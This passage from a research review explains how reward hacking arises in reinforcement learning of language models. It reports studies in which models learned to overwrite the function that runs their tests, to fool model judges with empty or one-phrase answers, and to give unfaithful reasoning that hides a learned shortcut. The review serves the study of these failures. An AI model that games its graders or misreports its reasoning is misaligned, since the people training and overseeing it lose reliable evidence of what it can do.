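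Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional correct grading would help. Using the faultless grader on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. With "python", the model still collapsed at that rate, though more slowly, and it avoided collapse only when every second step used the faultless grader. For a model that always includes the keyword, also getting the sum right raises the average reward by 0.1 when one step in ten uses the faultless grader, and by 0.5 when every second step does. In most cases the models kept the keyword but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both graders.

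### How honest reward competes with the fault

Exploits spread more easily when honest attempts earn little reward. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, Lyu and colleagues found that an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The reverse never happened. On hard problems, the judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so a trick that worked a third of the time was better than average. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, so the same trick was worse than average.

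Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks can also encourage an exploit. It asked the model to write short texts that followed rules about things like sentence length, and added the hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the visible reward required satisfying every rule, which the model almost never did, it took 38 steps for half of its texts to contain "silver". When only the easiest rule counted, which the model satisfied from the start, it took 47 steps. When the model could gradually improve its score, it took 58 steps in one setting and 77 in another.

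The two findings are compatible because the faults work differently. A wrong answer that fools a judge earns the same reward as a right one, so a model that already answers correctly gains nothing by fooling the judge. Prime Intellect's bonus was added to the visible reward, so it could still raise the total when the visible reward was at its maximum. When every text gets the same visible score, the attempts' rewards differ only by the bonus. An algorithm that divides by the standard deviation would then make a small bonus affect training as much as a large one.

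Two attempts to discourage the word "silver" backfired. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", so any use of the word broke a rule. The word spread further, apparently because the new rule also made the visible reward harder to earn. Telling the model not to write about metals moved the takeoff from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 in a three-billion-parameter model. The report gives only one figure per setting. Small differences, such as 47 against 51 steps, mean little because Deng and colleagues found that the timing varies considerably between runs with identical settings.

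A fault can also slow learning even if the behaviour it rewards never earns the most reward. Shang and colleagues show that under the ordinary gradient, an action's logit (the number that determines its probability) grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the faulty test fires half the time, and the agent uses A on 5% of attempts, B on 50% and C on 45%. The average reward is about 0.4. A has the larger advantage, but C's logit grows more than four times as fast because the agent uses C nine times as often. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay near a mediocre output like C for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

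Some grading errors therefore help. If a grader wrongly gave no reward for B's hasty patches, the agent would be less likely to settle on them and might learn careful repair sooner. Shang and colleagues call such errors beneficial. They class an error as benign if it concerns outputs that the policy hardly ever produces. Unless the output is among the best, an error is also usually benign if it gives the output less than the policy's initial average reward, because training then makes that output less likely. Harmful errors either reward a bad output more than the best one or reward it enough that the policy keeps producing it for a while.

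Their experiment on partial credit supports the idea. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to write texts that had to meet two requirements. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only texts that met both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. Exceptions included cases in which the model learned both requirements quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

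The theory has so far been a weak guide to choosing a grader. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models (networks that score answers) and tried to predict which reward models would work best by counting their ranking errors. Counting only the errors that their theory treats as potentially harmful usually gave better predictions than counting all of them. But the correlation with the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

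## Faulty tests, judges and simulators found in practice

Researchers planted most of the faults in these experiments, so they knew what triggered each one and how often it occurred. Developers who train models with ordinary graders often don't know what faults those graders have. Some unplanned faults have done little more than inflate the training reward, but exploiting others became the model's main way of earning it. The effect of a fault depends heavily on whether a single behaviour can trigger it on many different tasks.

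### Which way graders err

Most errors made by programs that compare answers with an answer key are rejections of right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that such checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7–14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were right, and most of these differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation. These errors slow learning at first and can lower the final result. In one comparison, correcting them raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

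Unit tests err mostly by passing wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports, and for each one a model has to write a patch that passes the project's tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% if it had only one try. On R2E-Gym, a similar collection used for training, it succeeded on at least 25% of tasks. A model in training may never produce the wrong patches that the attacker found.

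Repairing a test suite that accepts wrong patches can make it reject correct ones. In the same audit, language models wrote new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of these tests rejected the known correct patch.

Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, though not all do. Gupta and Joshi report the following error rates for three math graders. The third, a reward model, was tested on a separate set of answers, some deliberately corrupted.

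| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

If the errors were random, all three graders would still train a model in the right direction, because J is well above zero. But the rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, and training changes the answers being graded. In one test outside training, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

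### Leaky unit tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when a model trains on tests that let some wrong programs through. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used about a hundred extra tests per problem from a later project, MBPP+. The two setups were otherwise the same, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing them before seeing the data.

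Attempts earned the reward 8.37 percentage points more often with the original tests than with the extra tests, because some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang reports that these programs made up 8.82% of rewarded attempts, but the paper's pass rates show that they made up 8.82% of all attempts and about 15% of rewarded ones.

Failing an extra test did not always mean that a program was wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these false positives against written rules and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. About 7% of rewarded attempts therefore contained code verified as wrong. In many other cases, the extra tests were faulty because they rejected correct programs or used inputs that the problem did not allow.

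These rewards made little difference to what the model could do afterwards. Zhang used the extra tests to score both sets of runs on 292 new problems, and the runs trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The 90% interval ran from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But that margin was generous, because training had improved the model by less than three points on new MBPP problems and less than two on the other new problems. Although the result rules out a large loss, the interval still includes a loss of a third of what the model had learned.

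The false positives did not become much more common either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share was similar among the passing programs that Zhang sampled before training.

#### Why the model did not learn the fault

When a correct program and a wrong one that passes the tests appear in the same group, they get the same advantage. Method C wins in the running example only because it earns the reward more reliably than careful repair does. The wrong programs on MBPP did not earn it more reliably than correct ones. They looked like real attempts with a bug that three tests happened to miss, and a bug missed by one problem's tests was no use on the next problem. On the problem with the largest persistent group of false positives, all 55 verified wrong programs were different.

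In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs and pushed the model towards them. If the model had trained on the same problems often enough, it might have memorised the wrong programs that passed each one's tests.

It had little opportunity to do so. If 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of all attempts, the five runs made about 32,000 attempts, or 16 per step. With eight attempts in a group, that is two problems per step, so each run used each problem only about three times. Uncorrected errors did more harm to Zhu and Kang's database models, which were trained on their examples ten times. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that repetition caused the difference, but the small number of repeats is a plausible reason why Zhang found so little harm.

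Zhang's explanation is that the tests let through mistakes the model was already making. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs for each problem and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure predicted well which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang also sampled untrained models on 11 persistent sources of false positives. For 9 of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among false positives before training as after.

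Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results. The share of rewarded attempts that were false positives stayed about the same for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek. Runs of 800 steps with these two models also showed no increase in that share, although a rise of about four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs. If each step again covered two problems, even these longer runs used each problem only about six times.

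Zhang also looked for damage on the new problems whose own tests were leaky. On these, the Qwen runs trained with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than those trained with the extra tests, but the deepseek runs trained with the original tests scored 1.4 points higher. So although the leaky tests repeated their mistakes, as a broken check does, they affected learning over these short runs much as noise would.

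A deterministic checker can also have a fault that models can exploit on every task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule but checks only the labels the answer gives to a set of examples. Models trained with such rewards often listed the labels without giving a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run with this checker, the checker's reward kept rising after about step 250 while the true reward stalled.

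### Model judges

A model judge can have an even more general fault, where the same few words fool it on almost any question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from various subjects, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the response and a reference answer, and decided whether the response matched the reference.

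During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with the same short phrase, the kind that introduces a solution, and nothing else. The other responses were similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of all 5,000 responses as correct.

The model could produce the phrase in response to every question. Without the phrase, it would have had to solve about nine in ten questions to get as much reward. The run used REINFORCE, so the biases of GRPO did not cause the collapse. It also used a small KL penalty, which was too weak to prevent the collapse.

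An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal responses, this judge agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When Zhao and colleagues gave it ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, it accepted them 66.8% of the time on average across five sets of questions. The 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family agreed somewhat less with humans (0.80) but accepted the empty responses only 12.6% of the time.

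Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, acceptance of the empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, which supports this explanation. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

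#### Why only some runs collapsed

Zhao and colleagues report one collapsed run, which cannot show how often a faulty judge leads to collapse. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, ran the same training ten times with different random seeds. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 competition mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Each run included 8,000 attempts. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten in a second experiment on school mathematics. In both experiments, most of the responses that the judge wrongly approved were empty.

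Li and colleagues call a run collapsed if it had at least 200 false positives (2.5% of its attempts), so the label covers a wide range. Runs on the competition problems averaged 655 false positives, but Gupta and Joshi give a median of only 168, so a few runs produced most of them. At least one of the five collapsed runs had no more than 336.

Since the ten runs differed only in their random seeds, chance must have decided which of them collapsed. One possibility is that some runs never produced the empty response early enough for training to reinforce it. If the untrained model gave an empty response once in 10,000 attempts, about 45% of runs with 8,000 attempts would never produce one, unless training made it more common for some other reason. Gupta and Joshi report that the habit was usually established within about 170 steps, or 2,700 attempts, which leaves even less time for an empty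 response to appear. Luck in sampling would then decide whether the model learned a fault that was present in every run.

Experiments with other judges fit this explanation. One judge, Omni-Judge, had a fault that Li and colleagues knew about, but training against it did not collapse because the small model never produced the kind of response that triggered the fault. With another judge, general-verifier, all five runs collapsed. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, this judge made up an answer and approved it. A small model with a limit on its output length probably produces unfinished responses from the start, so every run would have encountered this fault.

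How often a model solves problems honestly also affects whether training collapses. When Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model with the original judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below their threshold for collapse. The larger model solved more problems, so an empty response had less of an advantage over a real attempt. A small model that happened to improve early might have been protected in the same way.

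Some of the collapses may have started as unstable training. Li and colleagues also ran ten seeds with a version of the judge retrained to reject strings known to fool such judges. The retraining protected it against empty responses too. None of these runs had many false positives, but in two of them the average response still shrank to fewer than 30 words. A run can therefore drift towards very short responses without much reward for them. With a judge that approves empty responses, the same drift would lead the model to produce them, and the reward would then reinforce them.

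### Tests that a model can overwrite

Some graders fail because the submitted program can change them. One openly available training environment uses medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, and a function runs the tests on each submission. A submission can replace this function with its own version, and wrong code then passes. The designers left this gap on purpose, but it resembles mistakes that developers could easily make. The prompt mentions the function by name but does not tell the model that it can replace it, and nobody trained or instructed the model to do so.

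Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the function in 0.09% of its attempts. In every observed run with the gap, the exploit became more common than correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model wrote wrong code and relied on the exploit in about 79% of attempts at new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. Models trained without the gap almost never replaced the function.

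The starting rate was low but high enough for every run to find the exploit. With 256 attempts per step, a rate of 0.09% gives about one try at the exploit every four steps, or around 20 in the first 90 steps even if training doesn't change the rate. Not all of these would work, but one that did could receive a large advantage on a hard problem where no other attempt passed.

The exploit also worked on every problem, unlike the bugs that leaky tests missed. The model learned it as a general method, since it kept replacing the function even in evaluations that renamed it.

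The attempts that solved the problem and also replaced the function show how an exploit can weaken a model's ability to solve problems honestly. When a program controls its own test, a right solution earns no more than a wrong one, so training no longer rewards the model for solving the problem. In some runs, wrong solutions gradually replaced right ones.

Other models have been slower to learn exploits of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a different environment where models could overwrite the tests. Only two of eight models learned the exploit from reinforcement learning alone. In another experiment, six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit. Two Qwen models then began to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four used it little or not at all.

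A model may also give up an exploit and later return to it. In another set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, early attempts to overwrite the grader failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded and became more common. This happened most readily when honest solutions earned little reward. By the end, the model Phi-4-mini was using the exploit in 99.9% of its attempts and could solve only 1.2% of the problems.

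### Simulators

Researchers found faults of this sort in simulated physics long before they trained language models. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, mostly from work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms keep the highest-scoring candidates and vary them to make new ones. Like policy-gradient methods, they favour whatever earns a high score.

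In one case, programs controlled the brakes for landing aircraft. The score penalised large forces on the plane, but the simulator could not store numbers above a certain size. Some programs applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned them a nearly perfect score. A force slightly below the limit would have scored very badly, so gradual improvement would not have led to this exploit. But once a program had exceeded the limit, the same force would earn the same score every time.

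Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that calculated movement in short time steps, which introduced small errors. These errors were negligible at ordinary speeds but built up when a body part moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

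## Correct answers reached by guessing or bad reasoning

Guessing falls between exploiting a simulator, which earns reward every time, and a one-off accident, which is no more likely to happen again. A model cannot repeat a particular lucky guess at will, but a habit of guessing succeeds at a steady rate, and training responds to that rate.

Suppose a model answers questions with four options and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. It can guess, which earns 0.25 on average, or try to work out the answer, which succeeds with probability s. The luck of any particular guess averages out of the expected update, but the average reward of 0.25 still affects it. If the model guesses half the time, the expected update towards working out the answer is 0.25 × (s − 0.25).

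A model that solves only 15% of the questions it tries therefore learns to guess, with an expected update of 0.025 per attempt, while a model that solves 60% learns to solve, with an expected update of 0.0875. With the average reward as the baseline, the average update towards solving is two standard errors from zero after about 28 attempts, and the average update towards guessing after about 250. The weak model has some time to raise its success rate above 25%, after which the expected update favours solving. But, as with method C, each guess uses an attempt in which the model could have practised solving.

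Guessing when stuck raises a model's expected score at any level of skill. A model that solves 60% of the questions and notices when it is stuck can guess on the other 40% and score 70% if a quarter of its guesses are right. Training never discourages these guesses, because a wrong answer gets no less reward than a blank one. As the model gets better at solving questions, it only has fewer left to guess on.

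Blind guessing is less likely to succeed when there are more possible answers. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand times. Lucky answers still outnumber soundly reasoned ones when sound reasoning is even rarer. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, independent researcher Deng (2026) examined 239 right answers to AIME problems that some small models solved and others never did. Two language models judged the reasoning, with a further review where they disagreed, and 231 answers (96.7%) rested on serious errors. In one, an untrained model added 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18, got 7/18 instead of 4/18, and still reached the right answer.

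Most of the 239 answers came from one trained model, which was right 174 times in about 102,000 attempts at 25 problems. One problem accounts for 74 of those correct answers. On the other 24, the model was right 0.10% of the time, the rate blind guessing would achieve. The 96.7% therefore applies to problems far beyond a model's ability and is weak evidence about problems it can often solve.

### The case that training favours sound reasoning

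Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding right answers also improves the reasoning behind them. They call reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. Their main assumption, called logical coherence, is that α is greater than β. They also assume that each GRPO group is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

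The average reward is then cα + (1 − c)β. Subtracting it from α and from β, and dividing by the standard deviation σ as GRPO does, gives the average advantages:

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) ÷ σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β) ÷ σ.

When α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for sound attempts and negative for flawed ones. For example, if a fifth of attempts are sound, α is 0.9, and β is 0.1, the average reward is 0.26. Before the division, sound attempts then get an average advantage of +0.64 and flawed attempts get −0.16. Some flawed attempts still earn a large positive advantage, but the failures of other flawed attempts outweigh it. Method A beats method B in the running example for the same reason.

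The assumption can fail when an answer key is wrong, because sound reasoning then earns no reward. Wen and colleagues also mention biases from a model's earlier training that happen to produce the right answer, which RLVR could reinforce. Since accurate and complete reasoning nearly always reaches the right answer, such a bias is more likely to shrink the gap between α and β than to reverse it. With a smaller gap, training favours sound reasoning less strongly.

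A more serious difficulty is the argument's last step, which concludes from these advantages that sound reasoning steadily becomes more common. A model can control whether it attempts a solution, but not directly whether its reasoning is sound. The weak model, for example, guesses half the time and solves 15% of the questions it tries. Its sound attempts are always right, while its failed attempts and guesses together are right 13.5% of the time, so α is far above β. Training still pushes it towards guessing because sound and failed solutions start in the same way. The tokens that start them receive the average reward of both, 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a guess.

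The conclusion follows if training multiplies the probability of each complete response by a factor based on its own advantage, as the natural policy gradient can in a simple policy. In a language model, responses share tokens and parameters, so the outcome also depends on how readily the model learns to turn failed solutions into sound ones.

The evidence from training is mostly favourable. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using a smaller language model to check the reasoning. With up to 1,024 tries at each AIME problem, the original model caught up with the trained one at finding at least one right answer. But when only right answers with sound reasoning counted, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 problems. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on a test with many physics questions.

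They also repeated the training to track how the reasoning changed. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning began rising in the first steps and continued to rise slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

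### Why flawed successes can persist

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. They call a right answer a flawed positive if at least one step of its reasoning is logically invalid. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, they found such steps in 20–40% of the right answers from three models. They then trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

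This does not contradict the inequality that Wen and colleagues prove. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a right answer reached by flawed reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning. Suppose training raises the probability of every right response by the same factor until no wrong ones remain.

| Kind of attempt | At the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
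| Sound reasoning, right answer | 14% | 42% | 70% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 6% | 18% | 30% |
| Wrong answer | 80% | 40% | 0% |

Sound reasoning becomes five times as common, as the theorem predicts, but so do correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, which remain 30% of all correct answers throughout. By the end, every attempt earns a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. More training would therefore not remove the remaining flawed reasoning.

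Wen and colleagues expected β to fall during training as accidental links between bad reasoning and right answers weakened. In the table, β rises from 7% to 31% by the halfway point, because training removes the flawed attempts that fail and keeps those that succeed. The flawed share can fall only if the same bad habit also produces wrong answers that training penalises, perhaps on other questions. The slow improvement Wen and colleagues measured suggests this happens to some extent.

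The flat average could also hide progress on individual questions. Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning was most common on questions that a model rarely got right. As a model improves, it starts to answer harder questions correctly, which adds more correct answers with flawed reasoning. These could offset a decline in flawed reasoning on the questions it could already answer. The two studies also used different models and judges, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

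#### Penalising flawed reasoning

When Ding and colleagues treated flawed successes as failures, the model learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024. They concluded that flawed successes help early on, when the model has few sound ones to learn from, and do harm later. Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a reward of 1 for a sound right answer, 0 for a flawed one and −1 for a wrong one. The group's average reward is the share of sound answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a flawed success is above average while wrong answers outnumber sound ones and below average afterwards. The method therefore first encourages flawed successes and later discourages them.

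Qwen2.5-32B trained with FAPO scored 42.4% on AIME 2024 and 33.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.9% and 29.5% after ordinary training. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. The model that judged the reasoning had also labelled the data used to train FAPO's detector, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid whatever that model marks as flawed. The accuracy gains do not depend on that model, and a small manual check of 20 correct answers per test also found fewer flaws.

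On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the flawed share was much higher, at 45.7%, and FAPO reduced it only to 42.0%. Guessing explains much of this high share. The model trained without FAPO scored 51%. If it solved some questions and guessed blindly at the rest, it would have solved 35% and guessed another 16% correctly, so about a third of its right answers would have been lucky. The penalty may have helped so little because the training problems were all in mathematics and had whole-number answers, which gave the model no practice with multiple choice.

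### Testing whether a success recurs

Another way to detect a lucky answer is to have the model finish the same reasoning again. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) kept the first 90% of the reasoning in each attempt and had the model write new endings. They used two models with about 30 billion parameters each and mathematics problems whose answers a program could check almost perfectly. When a short attempt at a hard problem was correct, its new endings were correct only about 74% of the time on average. Longer correct attempts were more reliable. Some wrong attempts had also been on the right track, since many of their new endings were correct.

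These results concern luck in the last part of an attempt, which is different from bad reasoning. If a model guesses on a four-option question in the last tenth of its attempt, it will guess again in each new ending and be right about a quarter of the time. If it guessed earlier and wrote the guess down, most new endings will repeat it, and the lucky answer will look reliable. An attempt with a logical error also passes the test if the error reliably leads to the right answer.

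Qian and colleagues turned the test into a training method by generating eight new endings for each attempt and replacing the attempt's original reward with the endings' average reward. This roughly doubles the computing needed to generate attempts. They compared the method with ordinary GRPO, which made 16 attempts per problem, and with a version that made 128.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO, 16 attempts | GRPO, 128 attempts | New endings |
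|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AIME 2025 | 88.3% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 93.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AIME 2026 | 89.6% | 91.5% | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 83.8% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2026 | 87.1% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

The gains were smaller or absent on AIME 2024 and mixed on programming tests. Qian and colleagues chose the version of each model with the best combined test score, which somewhat inflates the scores of all the trained models.

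For the first 90% of the reasoning, averaging the reward over new endings leaves its expected value unchanged. Apart from the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the method therefore reduces noise in these tokens' updates without changing their direction. This fits the theorem, since luck at the end of an attempt would slow the shift towards sound reasoning but not prevent it. However, if noise were the only problem, making 128 attempts should also have helped, but it made little difference.

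The method also changes which endings the model learns from. The new reward does not depend on how the original attempt ended, so on its own it would give the last tenth of the attempt no systematic credit. To restore some of that credit, Qian and colleagues also replace the original ending with one of the correct new endings when an attempt has a wrong answer but its new endings earn a positive advantage. They report that this replacement improved training, so the method's gains may come partly from learning better endings.

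The cut also has to come at the right place. Training made the model worse when the cut kept a quarter or less of the reasoning, because the new endings then mostly measured how hard the problem was. When the cut kept 99%, most of the gain on AIME 2025 and 2026 disappeared, because the answer was often already in the text and the new endings repeated it.

### Steps that merely accompany success

Outcome rewards also credit steps that contributed nothing. This credit cancels out on average for a step that is as common in failures as in successes, such as needlessly renaming a variable. But a useless step that is more common in successes can become more frequent as training reinforces them.

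Suppose a model tries to solve half of its questions, succeeding 60% of the time, and guesses at the other half, succeeding 25% of the time. It writes "let me set this out carefully" in 80% of its solutions and 20% of its guesses, but the phrase doesn't affect the result. Attempts with the phrase succeed 53% of the time and those without it 32%. As training raises the share of questions that the model tries to solve from 50% to 95%, the share of attempts containing the phrase rises from 50% to 77%. The phrase becomes more common because the model guesses less often. Training doesn't favor it among the solutions, where it is as common in failures as in successes.

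The calculation of average advantages applies to any property that is correlated with success. Wen and colleagues also use it to explain why responses grow longer during training, comparing long and short reasoning instead of sound and flawed reasoning. Long attempts succeed more often, so training favours length, even on simple problems that do not need it.

A reasoning step can also remain after it stops being useful. Early in training, writing out an intermediate result may help the model reach the answer, but the model may later learn to find the answer without writing anything down. The step then no longer affects the reward, so its expected update is zero, and training makes it neither more nor less common. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post, proposes that much of the reasoning in trained models is left over in this way.

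The post builds on *Do models say what they learn?*, an experiment that its researchers describe as incomplete. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to approve or reject loan applications and rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by nationality, or whichever attribute the rule used, but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning.

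According to the post, the rewards reinforced whatever reasoning happened to accompany the right decisions. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income. If the model discusses income, it will probably call a high income a good sign and make the wrong decision. Reasoning that doesn't mention income is then rewarded more, even though the model is learning to decide by income.

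The post's main prediction was that the trained model would make similar decisions without any written reasoning. A researcher from the loan experiment tested this by making the model answer immediately. Most decisions stayed the same, and accuracy fell slightly. This supports the claim that the reasoning had become unnecessary, but a single attribute settles the answer in this task, so reasoning was hardly needed from the start.

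The test did not show how the reasoning became unnecessary. The post suggests that written and unwritten ways of finding the answer compete during training, and that the mixture stops changing when learning stops, but nobody tracked this process in the loan experiment. The post also speculates that the same process may explain an OpenAI experiment in which a model wrote long, apparently useless reasoning after researchers penalised it for mentioning ways to cheat. In the discussion below the post, someone suggested that a penalty on length would remove useless reasoning, but nobody tested this either.

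In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers depended on its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and calculated how likely the model was to give the same final answer from that point. If that probability is close to its final value early in the reasoning, the rest of the reasoning made little difference. By this measure, the reasoning became less important during training on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle.

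Their second measure was how often another language model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone, with the answer removed, as it did when it also saw the question. This rate fell on 17 tasks. On some of them, the trained model's reasoning shrank to a vague plan while its accuracy improved.

The first measure will be low if the model works out the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and pads the rest, even though that first tenth was essential. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures ended low, this worked about as well as letting the model reason, or better, which is stronger evidence that the reasoning wasn't contributing to the answers.

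For such tasks, the theorem gives little reason to expect training to improve reasoning. A model that can find the answer without sound reasoning has a β almost as high as its α, and training pushes it towards sound reasoning in proportion to the difference. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise attributes after-the-fact justification to training that rewards accurate answers whether or not they depend on the reasoning. Both of Yu and colleagues' measures rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

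## Methods for removing luck from the reward signal

Making more attempts averages out luck, but attempts take time and compute, and an agent may settle on a bad habit before it has made enough of them. Other methods reduce the noise in each attempt by estimating how much of the reward was luck, comparing attempts under the same random conditions, or adjusting for a grader's known error rates. These methods can speed up learning when the luck is one-off, but they don't remove a reward that a quirk of the environment or a broken check gives for the behaviour itself. Removing that reward requires changing the environment or the grader.

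### Subtracting luck in hindsight

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. Alice plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be a strong player and scores the winning goal. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, a policy gradient makes everything Alice did more likely. An ordinary baseline does not prevent this, because Alice knew nothing about Megan before the game and expected to win half the time. The baseline is therefore 0, and the advantage of the win is +1.

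After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is. A hindsight baseline includes this kind of information, which the agent didn't have when it acted. Suppose teams with a player like Megan win 90% of their games. The hindsight baseline is then 0.8, so the win has an advantage of only +0.2, while a loss would have had an advantage of −1.8.

Bug difficulty could play the same role for the coding agent. Suppose half of all bugs are easy. Method A (careful repair) fixes 90% of the easy bugs and 30% of the hard ones, and method B (the hasty patch) fixes 50% and 10%, so their averages are the usual 60% and 30%. If the agent uses both methods equally often and learns afterwards how hard the bug was, its baseline is 0.7 for an easy bug and 0.2 for a hard one, instead of 0.45 for both. The average update is still 0.075 towards A, but it is two standard errors from zero after about 29 attempts instead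 of 40.

The baseline must not depend on anything the agent's choice affects. Careful repair (A) involves reading more files than hasty patching (B), so a baseline that used the number of files read could predict 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. Each method would then match its prediction on average, and the agent would never learn that A is better. The baseline can safely use the difficulty of the bug because neither method changes it.

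Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline can use hindsight information and keep the expected update correct if that information is independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. The advantages then vary no more than they would with an ordinary baseline. The hindsight information can also depend on the action if training multiplies the baseline by a correction factor, but this factor adds noise.

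Designers can sometimes choose by hand what information the baseline uses, such as what an opponent could see in the video game StarCraft II, but they have to know that the agent's action did not affect it. Mesnard and colleagues propose that the agent instead learn which later events help predict the reward, under a constraint that keeps information about its own actions out of the baseline.

### Splitting a reward into skill and luck

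Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the whole reward of an attempt into skill and luck. They describe two people who buy lottery tickets and choose their own numbers. Only one wins, but the two choices were equally good beforehand, so the difference between them is luck. To extend this to many steps, Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as an imaginary second player, called nature, who moves after each of the agent's actions. Their formula is

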